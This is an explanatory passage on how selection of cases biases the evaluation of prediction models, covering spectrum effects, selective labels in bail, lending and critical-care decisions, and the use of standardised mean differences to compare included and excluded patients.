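A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on who is tested, because advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and a healthy person is easier to clear than one with a similar complaint. Spectrum bias is the error that arises when a study's ill and well people do not cover the range of cases the test will be used on. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein's 1978 paper. They prefer the name "spectrum effect", because a test's performance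 really does differ between groups and the difference need not come from a mistake. Their example is a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either plainly pregnant or a companion who almost certainly isn't, so the test looks better than it would in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also simulated a disease defined by a threshold on a bodily measurement, such as blood sugar, which the test measures with error. Most of the people it misclassifies are close to the threshold. When 20% of people had the disease and the measurement followed a single bell curve, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the same share had the disease but the ill and the well formed two separate humps, with few people in between, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. A study that recruits patients from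 a hospital and healthy people from the community tends to create two humps.

Correcting a study's precision for the frequency of disease is not always enough, because the test's sensitivity and specificity can also differ between the study's participants and ordinary patients. In another of their hypothetical cases, a family doctor reads that a test for bacterial infection has 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 orthopaedic patients, and its precision, the share of positive results that were correct, was 96%. The doctor knows that about 10% of patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, and uses the study's sensitivity and specificity to calculate a precision of 78%. But among ordinary patients the test has 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, so its precision is only 50%.

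Selection can distort a modern model's measured performance just as much. In *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of neural network on two datasets from one Californian health system to predict which adults with mild asthma would have a serious attack within a year. The cohort dataset followed all 199,010 eligible patients from a reference date, and 6.5% had an attack. The case–control dataset consisted of 86,424 asthma visits that preceded an attack and 309,517 that did not, so attacks followed 22% of the visits. With the cohort data, the average AUC was 0.70 and precision among the highest-scoring fifth was 14%. With the case–control data, the figures were 0.85 and 64%.

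The formula for precision separates two causes of that gap. If the case–control models kept their sensitivity of 59.8% and specificity of 90.8% but attacks were as rare as in the cohort, precision would be about 31%. The lower frequency of attacks therefore explains the fall from 64% to 31%, and weaker discrimination explains the rest. The reason for the weaker discrimination is less clear, because the two sets of models differed in more than their test cases. The case–control data described patients at the time of an asthma visit, not on a common reference date, and contained more than six times as many attacks to learn from.

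Xie and colleagues then tested both sets of models at a sister organisation in the north-western United States. The AUCs were 0.71 and 0.85, almost the same as before. Testing at another site is usually a stricter check than a random split, but here the data from both sites had been sampled in the same way. The results show that the models perform similarly at the two organisations, but not that a clinic using the case–control model on all its asthma patients would see an AUC of 0.85.

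### Comparing groups of patients

Differences in case mix also complicate the usual check for unfair models, which is to compute performance separately for each group and treat a lower figure as a warning. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined their earlier model for predicting which surgical patients in Michigan would still be filling opioid prescriptions months later. Although Black patients made up less than 5% of the 24,040 people in the data, the model's AUC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A second model, for patients who had not been taking opioids before surgery, had an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, but this difference could be due to chance.

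The Black patients varied more in their pain scores and in their neighbourhoods' levels of disadvantage, and more of them had a very high or very low predicted risk. As in the three-group example, a wide spread of risk makes ranking easier. To test this explanation, Ladhania and colleagues matched each Black patient in the test data with the one or two most similar White patients. They measured similarity by a propensity score, here the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics is Black. Matching reduced the standardised mean differences between the groups, which are differences in averages expressed in standard deviations. The AUC for White patients rose from 0.86 to 0.88 with one match per Black patient and to 0.89 with two.

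After matching, the difference between Black and White patients was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the difference had disappeared, because matching discarded most of the White patients and the interval around the 0.88 estimate ran from 0.83 to 0.94. Based on the estimates, matching removed roughly a third to a half of the gap. Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patients' characteristics explain much of the disparity, which is fair if "much" can mean half or less.

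The result's implications for bias are more debatable. The study presents the narrowing as a sign of possible "upstream bias", meaning bias that enters the data before anyone trains a model, for instance through unequal access to care. It acknowledges that matching cannot prove this or rule out unmeasured differences and errors in the recorded outcomes. A simpler possibility is that the data describe both groups accurately and the groups differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a model that gives everyone the correct probability will generally perform differently across groups whose inputs or outcome rates differ. AUC can therefore be unequal even when the model's probabilities are correct and the data are representative.

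Pfohl and colleagues also work out that controlling for inputs should remove such a gap if the model does not use group membership and people with the same inputs have the same outcome probability in both groups. If a gap remains for such a model after exact matching on every input, and chance cannot explain it, group membership must help predict the outcome even when the inputs are known. They tried a related method on US census data, weighting the whole population to resemble each racial or ethnic group in turn. Differences in inputs accounted for more of the performance gaps in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance.

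A model can still be poor even if the performance gap between groups disappears after matching. When outcome probabilities depend on inputs in the same way in both groups, any model will perform the same in both groups on people with identical inputs. If the model is poor mainly for kinds of people who are common in one group, matching hides the problem by comparing them with the few similar people in the other group, for whom the model is just as poor. If selection into the data depended on the outcome differently in each group, neither the raw nor the matched comparison describes the target population without an assumption about how selection worked.

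### How large is the drop?

Measuring the effect of selection directly requires the outcomes of excluded patients, which researchers seldom have. Chauhan and colleagues therefore started with complete data and simulated the exclusion of some patients. They predicted diabetes from 70,692 responses to a US telephone survey and COVID-19 from 20,352 Mexican patient records. In these two real datasets, a patient's chance of inclusion depended on a randomly weighted sum of the inputs, so the excluded outcomes were missing at random. In a third, artificial dataset, inclusion also depended on the outcome. They excluded 5% to 40% of patients, trained a neural network on the rest and compared its AUC for included test patients with its AUC for all test patients.

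Averaged over many settings, the AUC for all patients was lower by 2% for COVID-19, 3% for diabetes and just over 7% in the artificial data. In the worst setting in the artificial data, it dropped by 22%. Selection was not always harmful, because some excluded patients were easy cases that the model classified correctly without being trained on similar patients, and including them can raise the AUC.

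Averaging performance over all patients hides how poorly a model can do on the excluded ones. Chauhan and colleagues tested three existing methods that try to correct for selection. The AUC for excluded patients was lower than for included patients by 5% to 8% in the COVID-19 data, 15% to 33% in the diabetes data and 43% to 56% in the artificial data, where the predictions for excluded patients were close to random guessing.

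The artificial data exaggerate the usual danger because of how the simulation chose patients. It applied a second rule, unrelated to the one that generated the outcomes, and included a patient only if the second rule's output differed from the outcome. The opposite of that output therefore predicts the outcome perfectly among included patients and is always wrong among excluded ones. A network trained on the included patients cannot distinguish this accidental pattern from the real one. The example is a valid warning about data missing not at random, but hospitals do not choose patients in such a contrived way, and the 2% and 3% from the real datasets are a better guide to milder selection.

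Chauhan and colleagues propose that a model should make predictions only for the kinds of patient it was trained on. Their method, T-Net, trains one network to identify patients who would have been included and another to predict the outcome. Patients whom the first network rejects go to a clinician without a prediction. A variant called MT-Net combines the two tasks in a single network, which helped when data were scarce. On the real datasets, T-Net's AUC stayed within 0.005 of the AUC for included patients, whereas the corrective methods sometimes did worse than no correction.

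This comparison favours T-Net, because its score covers only the patients it accepts, while the corrective methods made predictions for everyone. If the data in the two-group example contained nobody from group B, a system like T-Net could score 95% accuracy by declining to assess half of the population. That may be the right choice if clinicians have time to see those patients, and it is more honest than claiming 95% accuracy for everyone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting patients could deepen inequality if most of those rejected belong to groups that medicine already serves poorly.

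T-Net also relies on the recorded inputs to show who would have been included. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, illness is far more common among tested than untested people with a normal examination, but the two groups have identical recorded inputs, so T-Net would have to accept both or reject both.

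## What happens when outcomes are recorded only for cases that someone chose?

A judge who refuses bail keeps the defendant in jail until trial, so nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. A bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, and a doctor who decides against a biopsy leaves the diagnosis unconfirmed. All three decisions produce selective labels, meaning that the dataset has everyone's inputs but only some people's outcomes.

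Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which focuses on decisions that depend on unrecorded information. For example, a judge may notice how a defendant behaves in court, and that behaviour may also predict the outcome. The data are then missing not at random. A developer who wants to show that a model would decide better than the judges must also test it on outcomes that the judges' own decisions produced. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) treats this difficulty as central to the subject.

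Selective labels also tend to violate overlap, the condition that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of being in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain why in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). If every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, no such defendant appears among the labelled cases, however large the dataset grows.

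### Correcting a diagnostic test for unchecked patients

The problem is easiest to solve when the decision depends only on something the dataset records. In medical screening, patients with a positive result usually go on to a definitive examination, and few of the others do. Suppose that 1,000 patients take a screening test:

| Test result | Patients | Checked | Ill among checked | Well among checked |
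|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 200 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Negative | 800 | 80 | 8 | 72 |

Calculated from only the 280 checked patients, the test's sensitivity is 160 / 168, or 95%, and its specificity is 72 / 112, or 64%. Both figures are wrong because of verification bias, since the checked group includes every patient with a positive result but only a tenth of those with a negative one.

Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction estimates how many of the unchecked patients are ill. Among the checked patients with a negative result, 8 of 80 were ill, or 10%. Applying that share to all 800 patients with a negative result gives 80 ill and 720 well. The corrected sensitivity is 160 / 240, or 67%, and the corrected specificity is 720 / 760, or 95%. The test rarely gives a false positive, but it misses a third of ill patients, although it seemed to catch nearly all of them before the correction.

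In general, if n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of patients with positive and negative results, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares found ill among those checked,

sensitivity = n₊p₊ / (n₊p₊ + n₋p₋),

specificity = n₋(1 − p₋) / [n₋(1 − p₋) + n₊(1 − p₊)].

The correction works because selecting cases by an input does not change the chance of the outcome given that input. Among the checked patients, 80% of those with a positive result and 10% of those with a negative result are ill, and the same rates hold for all patients. Sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, so both also depend on how many patients with each result the doctors checked.

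This correction requires the data to be missing at random, meaning that among patients with the same test result, those whom doctors checked must be as likely to be ill as those they did not. If the doctors chose the 80 patients because of worrying symptoms, the other 720 are probably healthier. If only 5% of those 720 were ill, the true sensitivity would be 160 / 204, or 78%, while the specificity would still be 95%. When the dataset records what guided the doctors, analysts can do the calculation separately for each combination of findings. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the calculation in this way to three screening tests. When the dataset lacks this information, the correction can fail. Schubert and colleagues point out that doctors choose whom to test partly on information that a model does not see.

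The correction can also be very imprecise, even when its assumption holds. In the example, each of the eight ill patients with a negative result stands for ten people. Accounting for sampling error alone, the 95% interval around 8 out of 80 runs from about 4% to 19%, which corresponds to a sensitivity from 82% down to 52%.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study of 5,000 people using a test with a true AUC of 0.750. About 10% of people had the definitive examination, chosen with a probability that depended only on their test result. Over 2,000 repetitions, the AUC corrected for this selection averaged 0.758, but the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers calculate that the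 study was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had the definitive examination.

Checking more people does not help unless it finds more of the missed cases. When the simulation checked 60% of people but almost none with low test results, the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. A published study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer had the same weakness. It found no ill patients with negative swabs, so it reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Finding one would have reduced that figure to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 ill patients with negative scans, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its corrected sensitivity of 65% by only three percentage points.

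### Lenient and strict judges

In bail cases, no recorded test result explains the judge's decision, so filling in the missing outcomes for detained defendants requires an assumption about how good the judges' decisions were. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five methods. One labels every detained defendant as someone who would have missed court, which assumes that every decision to detain was correct. Another trains only on released defendants, as if the others' outcomes were missing for reasons unrelated to whether they would have missed court.

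Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges instead of filling in missing outcomes. Their method, contraction, needs a court that assigns defendants to judges at random, or nearly so. Each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that were not recorded, and a defendant whom a strict judge detained could just as easily have come before a lenient one.

Suppose each judge handles 1,000 defendants. Judge A, the most lenient, releases 900, of whom 150 miss their court date. Judge B releases 700, of whom 90 miss theirs. To find out how a model would do at B's release rate, the analyst takes A's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are known, and removes the 200 the model scores as riskiest. If 60 of the remaining 700 missed court, the model's result is 60 missed dates per 1,000 defendants, compared with B's 90.

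The method fails if the court gives A the easier cases, because the model would then get credit for A's low-risk defendants. It also can't evaluate a release rate above A's 90%. And A's 100 detained defendants stay detained in the calculation, although A may have chosen them using information the model lacks. A model acting alone would choose its own 300 people to detain and might release some of those 100. The figure of 60 therefore describes a model working on cases that A has already screened, which matters less when the judge is more lenient.

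Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to study American bail decisions. Their simulation suggested that following a model's predictions could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. These estimates are for an untried policy and depend on the comparison between judges being fair.

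Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe contraction as a heuristic and ask what random assignment can establish in principle. They treat the judge as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who is released but has no other connection with the outcome. Under one further assumption, the judges' records determine the outcome probability exactly. For two judges and defendants with the same recorded inputs, the formula is

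P(misses court) = [P(released and misses | A) − P(released and misses | B)] / [P(released | A) − P(released | B)].

The invented figures give (0.15 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.70), or 30%. That cannot be right, because it implies that 300 of every 1,000 defendants would miss court. Only 150 of the defendants A released missed court, so the other 150 would have to come from the 100 A detained.

The error comes from the extra assumption, which requires the gap between the judges' chances of releasing a person to be unrelated to that person's risk. Real judges tend to agree about the safest defendants and disagree about doubtful ones. If A would release everyone B would, 30% is the rate among the 200 additional people A releases, who are riskier than average. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

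Random assignment alone gives only a range for the overall rate. The 100 people whom A detained would have missed between 0 and 100 court dates, so the overall rate lies between 15% and 25%. B's records allow anything from 9% to 39%, so they don't narrow that range. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest possible ranges for any number of judges and train classifiers to do well within them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range when the judge sees information that isn't in the data, but obtains an exact answer when the data are missing at random and overlap holds. The judges' records can be useful for training even when they give only a range. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used the assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for the missing outcomes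 and obtained more accurate predictions.

### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders can approve a few applicants at random and see who repays, an experiment that courts cannot easily run. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used a sample of such applicants from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, to check corrections for selection bias against whether those applicants actually repaid.

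The data from the lender, Monedo, contained 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 rejected ones and 1,967 whom it had approved at random, with 2,409 recorded inputs for each. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months. Among accepted applicants 39% of loans went bad, compared with 66% in the random sample. The dataset probably includes only some of the rejected applicants. Leaving out the random sample, 69% of the applicants in the data were accepted, but Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If Monedo had really accepted 69%, the rate of bad loans in the random sample could not have exceeded 58%, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted.

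The study began with a simulation in which every applicant's outcome was known. A simulated lender scored 500 batches of applicants in turn, accepted those with the lowest predicted risk, learned only their outcomes and retrained its model. The main measure was the bad rate, the share of bad loans among the applicants the model would accept. The bad rate appeared to be 0.014 when the model was tested on previously accepted applicants, but it was 0.21 among new applicants. The first figure was lower because earlier versions of the model had already screened out most of the bad borrowers from that test group.

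To correct the evaluation, Kozodoi and colleagues add the rejected applicants to the test set with provisional outcomes, a method they call Bayesian evaluation. Each rejected applicant first gets a prior probability of default, such as the score from the model the lender was using at the time. The computer then draws a random outcome for each of them, so an applicant with a prior of 0.8 counts as a defaulter in about 80% of draws. It calculates the performance measure on accepted and rejected applicants together, repeats both steps many times and averages the results.

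On the real data, they compared each method's estimates with the model's performance on the random sample. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) for four measures. The partial AUC covers only thresholds that catch at least 80% of bad loans. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

| Evaluation method | Error in AUC | Error in partial AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad rate |
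|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.123 | 0.098 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 0.128 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust estimate | – | – | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Reweighting did little because it only changes how much each accepted applicant counts, so it cannot account for kinds of applicants the lender always rejected. The doubly robust estimate, which combines weights with a model of the loss, did worse than no correction. However, Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt it to credit scoring, and it cannot estimate an AUC.

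The Bayesian result depends on the prior because the method adds no new information about rejected applicants. If the old model ranked them wrongly, a new model that repeats its mistakes will score higher than one that corrects them. Monedo's prior was evidently good enough, but only the random sample could show that. In the simulation, worse priors gave worse estimates, although even badly corrupted priors gave better estimates than ignoring the rejected applicants. The test set must also contain accepted and rejected applicants in the right proportions.

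Kozodoi and colleagues then asked whether using rejected applicants' records in training, for example by assigning outcomes to those applicants, can improve the model itself. Lenders call this practice reject inference. The results below all come from the random sample.

| Training method | What it does | AUC | Brier score | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | Trains on accepted applicants only | 0.798 | 0.182 | 0.239 |
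| Label all as bad | Assumes that every rejected applicant would default | 0.668 | 0.235 | 0.314 |
| Bias-removing autoencoder | Transforms the inputs so that the groups look more alike | 0.730 | 0.216 | 0.306 |
| Bivariate probit | Models acceptance and default together | 0.744 | 0.212 | 0.302 |
| Bureau scores | Labels rejected applicants from their credit-bureau scores | 0.798 | 0.186 | 0.251 |
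| Hard cutoff | Labels them by whether predicted risk passes a threshold | 0.803 | 0.183 | 0.246 |
| Two-step Heckman | Models acceptance first, then default | 0.803 | 0.183 | 0.238 |
| Parcelling | Labels them at random, at a set rate for each band of risk | 0.804 | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the population | 0.804 | 0.184 | 0.235 |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only selected rejected applicants, in rounds | 0.817 | 0.176 | 0.221 |

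The last method, their own, first discards the rejected applicants least like the accepted ones, because guesses about them would be unreliable, and those most like the accepted ones, because they add little. A logistic regression then labels the remaining applicants it can classify with the most confidence, marking more as bad than as good. A stronger model, made of many decision trees, trains on the enlarged dataset. The cycle repeats until Bayesian evaluation shows no further improvement. Of these steps, discarding applicants at the start contributed the most.

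Self-learning lowered the bad rate from 23.9% to 22.1%, or about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 accepted. The other methods ranged from a tiny improvement to serious harm. The gain from self-learning is less certain than it appears from the paper's very small standard errors, because all 100 trials reused the same 1,967 people. An AUC of 0.80 from a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.01, although a comparison of two models on the same people is more precise. The evidence also comes from the method's designers, who used data from one lender. In the simulation, self-learning helped mainly when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants, and the Heckman model did better than self-learning once staff had overridden more than 20% of the lending model's decisions for unrecorded reasons.

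Correcting the evaluation made a larger difference than correcting the training. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender could raise profits by about 8% by using Bayesian evaluation to choose its acceptance rate, assuming loan sizes and interest rates typical of American consumer loans. An earlier paper, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), used another random sample to check the usual evaluation. It trained one type of model with many settings and ranked the results by AUC, first on accepted applicants and then on the random sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so choosing the model that performed best on accepted applicants was about as good as choosing one at random.

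A random sample would have prevented that mistake, but it is expensive. Of the 1,967 loans Monedo approved at random, about 1,300 (66%) were bad.

### Models that choose their own training data

When a lender uses a model to approve loans, only the approved loans produce outcomes for training the next model. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated 500 rounds of this process. The model improved as data accumulated, but its bad rate (the share of approved borrowers who default) averaged about six percentage points higher than that of a model trained on all applicants' outcomes.

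*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies models that people respond to, for example by changing their finances to qualify for a loan. Earlier work had shown that repeatedly retraining such a model converges under certain conditions, provided that the developer sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when outcomes are available only for accepted people, the result of retraining can be as far from the right model as the range of allowed models permits. Their proof uses an example in which nobody responds to the model, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure.

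In terms of loans, the example has two groups of applicants, all of whom would repay. Group A makes up 10% of applicants and group B 90%. The model has a single parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum. It predicts a repayment probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) for group A and 1 / (1 + e^θ) for group B, so raising the prediction for one group lowers it for the other. The lender accepts anyone with a predicted probability of at least 50%.

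If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best choice would be θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, and the lender would accept them all. But if the lender starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only group A, all of whom repay, and retraining on their outcomes pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model now predicts that 99.3% of group A and 0.7% of group B will repay. Because the lender never lends to group B, no later outcome can show that the prediction for that group is wrong. The model is artificially rigid, and a more flexible one could rate both groups highly, but it would still have no data on group B.

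Valdrighi and colleagues propose to keep the rejected people in the training objective. The developer states a lower and an upper limit for each person's outcome probability, and the training uses a penalty at least as large as the worst expected loss within those limits. They prove that each retraining step then stays within a calculable distance of the step that full data would have produced. For logistic regression, that distance is proportional to

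E[(1 − S)(u(X) − l(X))],

where l and u are the lower and upper limits. It shrinks as the lender accepts more people or narrows the limits. In a lending experiment, the method came close to retraining with complete outcomes. Limits of 0 and 1 are always valid but say nothing, so the practical benefit depends on how much the developer knows about people whom the lender has rejected.

### When treatment hides the outcome

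Random approval is impossible in some settings. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), a decision to limit treatment or another fatal event, such as organ failure, hid whether they would have recovered.

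When patients died after doctors withdrew treatment, developers have often recorded the deaths as failures to recover. A model trained on those labels largely learns which patients doctors stopped treating. If doctors then rely on its predictions, they will withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths will appear to confirm the predictions.

Shen and colleagues used expert judgement in place of the hidden outcomes. Three to five clinicians had reviewed a summary of each case and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues scored models separately on the two groups of patients, using real outcomes for those whose outcomes were known and agreement with the experts for the rest.

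Models with similar AUCs on the patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the other patients, and the usual evaluation would not have shown the difference. Shen and colleagues could make a neural network trained on both known outcomes and expert estimates agree more closely with the experts, but this generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes. Which model is better depends partly on how far one trusts the experts. They gained their experience in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment from patients who look unlikely to recover, so they may share the pessimism that left those patients' outcomes unknown. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as a record of what the experts believe, without claiming that those beliefs are correct.

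## How do standardised mean differences show who was left out?

If a database still holds the records of excluded cases, researchers can compare them with the included cases, one variable at a time. The standardised mean difference (SMD) puts these comparisons on a common scale, so that a gap in age can stand beside a gap in blood pressure. It is the difference between the two groups' means divided by a pooled standard deviation:

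SMD = (mean₁ − mean₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2],

where 1 stands for the included cases, 0 for the excluded ones and s for a group's standard deviation. Suppose that the included patients have a mean age of 62 (standard deviation 14) and the excluded patients a mean age of 55 (standard deviation 16). The pooled standard deviation is √[(196 + 256) / 2], or 15.0, so the SMD is 7 / 15.0 = 0.47. If ages follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the excluded patients are younger than the average included patient.

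For a yes-or-no variable, the mean is the share p of cases with a "yes", and the variance is p(1 − p). The formula becomes

SMD = (p₁ − p₀) / √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / 2}.

If 70% of the included patients and 62% of the excluded ones are women, the SMD is 0.08 / 0.472 = 0.17. The same eight-point gap gives an SMD of 0.34 if the shares are 10% and 2%, because the standard deviation is smaller when a characteristic is rare.

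The denominator varies between sources. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, divides by the standard deviation of only one group. In the age example, this would give 0.50 with the included group's standard deviation and 0.44 with the excluded group's.

Among the stroke patients described at the start, some SMDs between those with and without a lactate test were very large. The percentages imply an SMD of 1.48 for being on a ventilator and 0.98 for sepsis, but only 0.09 for death within a year.

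### Why not use a p-value?

Many studies compare included and excluded cases with significance tests. The p-value from such a test is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the difference, so a trivial difference can be significant in a large dataset, and a serious one may not reach significance when there are few cases.

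*Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* (Austin, 2009) uses data on 9,104 Canadian heart-attack patients to compare those who were prescribed a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with those who were not. The p-value was below 0.001 for both blood sodium and a history of high cholesterol, but the standardised mean difference was 0.08 for blood sodium and 0.91 for a history of high cholesterol.

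*NHANES‐Derived Machine Learning Model for Early Identification of Frailty Risk in CKM* excluded 2,293 people with incomplete data. The excluded people were more likely than those included to have high blood pressure (52.1% against 47.1%) and to have left school early (28.7% against 14.7%). Both p-values were below 0.001, but the standardised mean differences, calculated from these percentages, are 0.10 for high blood pressure and 0.34 for leaving school early, so the two groups differed more in schooling than in blood pressure.

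*Explanatory Modeling of Tuberculosis Treatment Outcomes* excluded 412 of 694 patients because of missing data and found no significant difference in treatment success between the excluded and included patients (p = 0.071). It also described the difference as negligible because Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories, was 0.069. But with two groups of similar size, Cramér's V is about half the standardised mean difference (SMD). The reported test result implies an SMD of about 0.14, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a considerable one.

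Stuart gives another reason not to use significance tests to measure balance, meaning how similar the recorded variables are in two groups. In an earlier demonstration, randomly discarding people from one group seemed to improve balance, but only because tests on fewer people are less likely to detect a difference.

A larger sample does not systematically raise the SMD, but it does make the estimate more precise. Austin gives a formula for how much an SMD varies by chance when the true difference is zero. For a continuous variable and two independent groups of n₁ and n₀ cases, 95% of SMDs will fall within

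±1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀).

This range is ±0.28 with 100 cases in each group and ±0.09 with 1,000. An SMD of 0.2 could therefore easily be due to chance in a small study but is strong evidence of a real difference in a large one, so it helps to report an interval with the SMD.

### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often treat an SMD below 0.1 or 0.2 as acceptable. The value of 0.2 comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large effects. *Assessing Distributional Covariate Balance After Weighting* (Linden, 2026) traces 0.1 to *Validating recommendations for coronary angiography following acute myocardial infarction* (Normand, Landrum and colleagues, 2001), a study of whether older heart-attack patients benefited from having their heart's arteries examined. A third limit, 0.25, comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Stuart explains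 that above this limit, researchers should not trust a regression to adjust for the remaining differences between treated and untreated people.

An SMD of 0.1 is a small difference. Austin calculates that for two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, group membership would explain only 0.25% of the variable's variance. Austin also reports no clear consensus on the threshold and suggests that it should depend on how strongly the variable predicts the outcome. Linden calls 0.1 a convention, not an empirically established boundary.

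*MOSIC* (2025), a paper on identifying groups of patients who benefit from a treatment, shows how much freedom researchers have in choosing a threshold. It used 0.2 as its main threshold because its two sets of patients, 13,361 and 6,516 people, were "relatively small", and cited Austin's warning that chance alone can produce SMDs above 0.2 in modest samples. That warning applies to much smaller samples. In Austin's data, with 2,430 matched pairs of patients, chance would rarely have produced an SMD above 0.06. The looser threshold would be easier to defend if some of the groups compared in *MOSIC* were small. The paper also reports results for a threshold of 0.1, which flagged more variables as unbalanced but did not change its main conclusions.

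Large experiments give a better idea of what SMDs look like with and without selection. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) examined 86 characteristics of the users in each experiment. Four of the five researchers work for Meta. In 3,204 experiments, Meta randomly decided which users could see an advertisement, and only 0.16% of the SMDs between the two groups exceeded 0.2. Another 181,890 experiments compared the audiences of different advertisements. Meta also assigned these users at random, but its algorithms then selected which of them saw each advertisement, and 22% of the SMDs exceeded 0.2.

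Studies of selection take their SMD thresholds from comparisons of treatments. *Association of non-conventional lipid-inflammatory parameters with incident hypertension risk*, for example, compared the 6,891 people it analysed with the 10,817 it excluded and considered SMDs below 0.1 acceptable. Treatment studies check SMDs because a difference between the groups could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. A developer instead wants to know whether a model trained on the included cases will work on the excluded ones, and none of these works derives a threshold for that purpose.

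### Which groups to compare

A study can compare its included cases with the excluded ones or with everyone who was eligible, and the two comparisons can give very different SMDs. The mean for everyone already contains the included cases, so

included mean − overall mean = (share excluded) × (included mean − excluded mean).

Linden uses the general form of this identity in *Cohen's f or Mean Standardized Differences?* (2026), a paper on comparing several treatments at once. If a dataset includes 90% of cases, the gap between the included cases and all cases is a tenth of the gap between the included and excluded cases. In the age example, the overall mean would be 61.3. Comparing the included patients with all patients would reduce the SMD from 0.47 to 0.05, well under the usual threshold, even though the same patients are excluded.

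Both figures can be useful. The smaller one measures how far the dataset's average is from the target population's. The larger one measures how unusual the excluded people are, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model on them.

*Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that calculates SMDs each time a study excludes cases. Medical papers commonly include a flow diagram showing how many cases remain after each step, and Equiflow adds how the sample's composition changed. Its SMDs compare the sample before and after a step, so they are smaller when the step removes few cases.

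The first example is a hypothetical study of whether troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, predicts death in patients with sepsis in American intensive care units. The researchers first exclude patients with known heart disease, then those without sepsis, then those without a troponin measurement.

| | All patients | No known heart disease | Sepsis | Troponin measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
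| Number of patients | 126,750 | 117,489 | 17,161 | 1,094 |
| Mean age | 62.8 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| Mean severity score | 57.3 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 76.3 |
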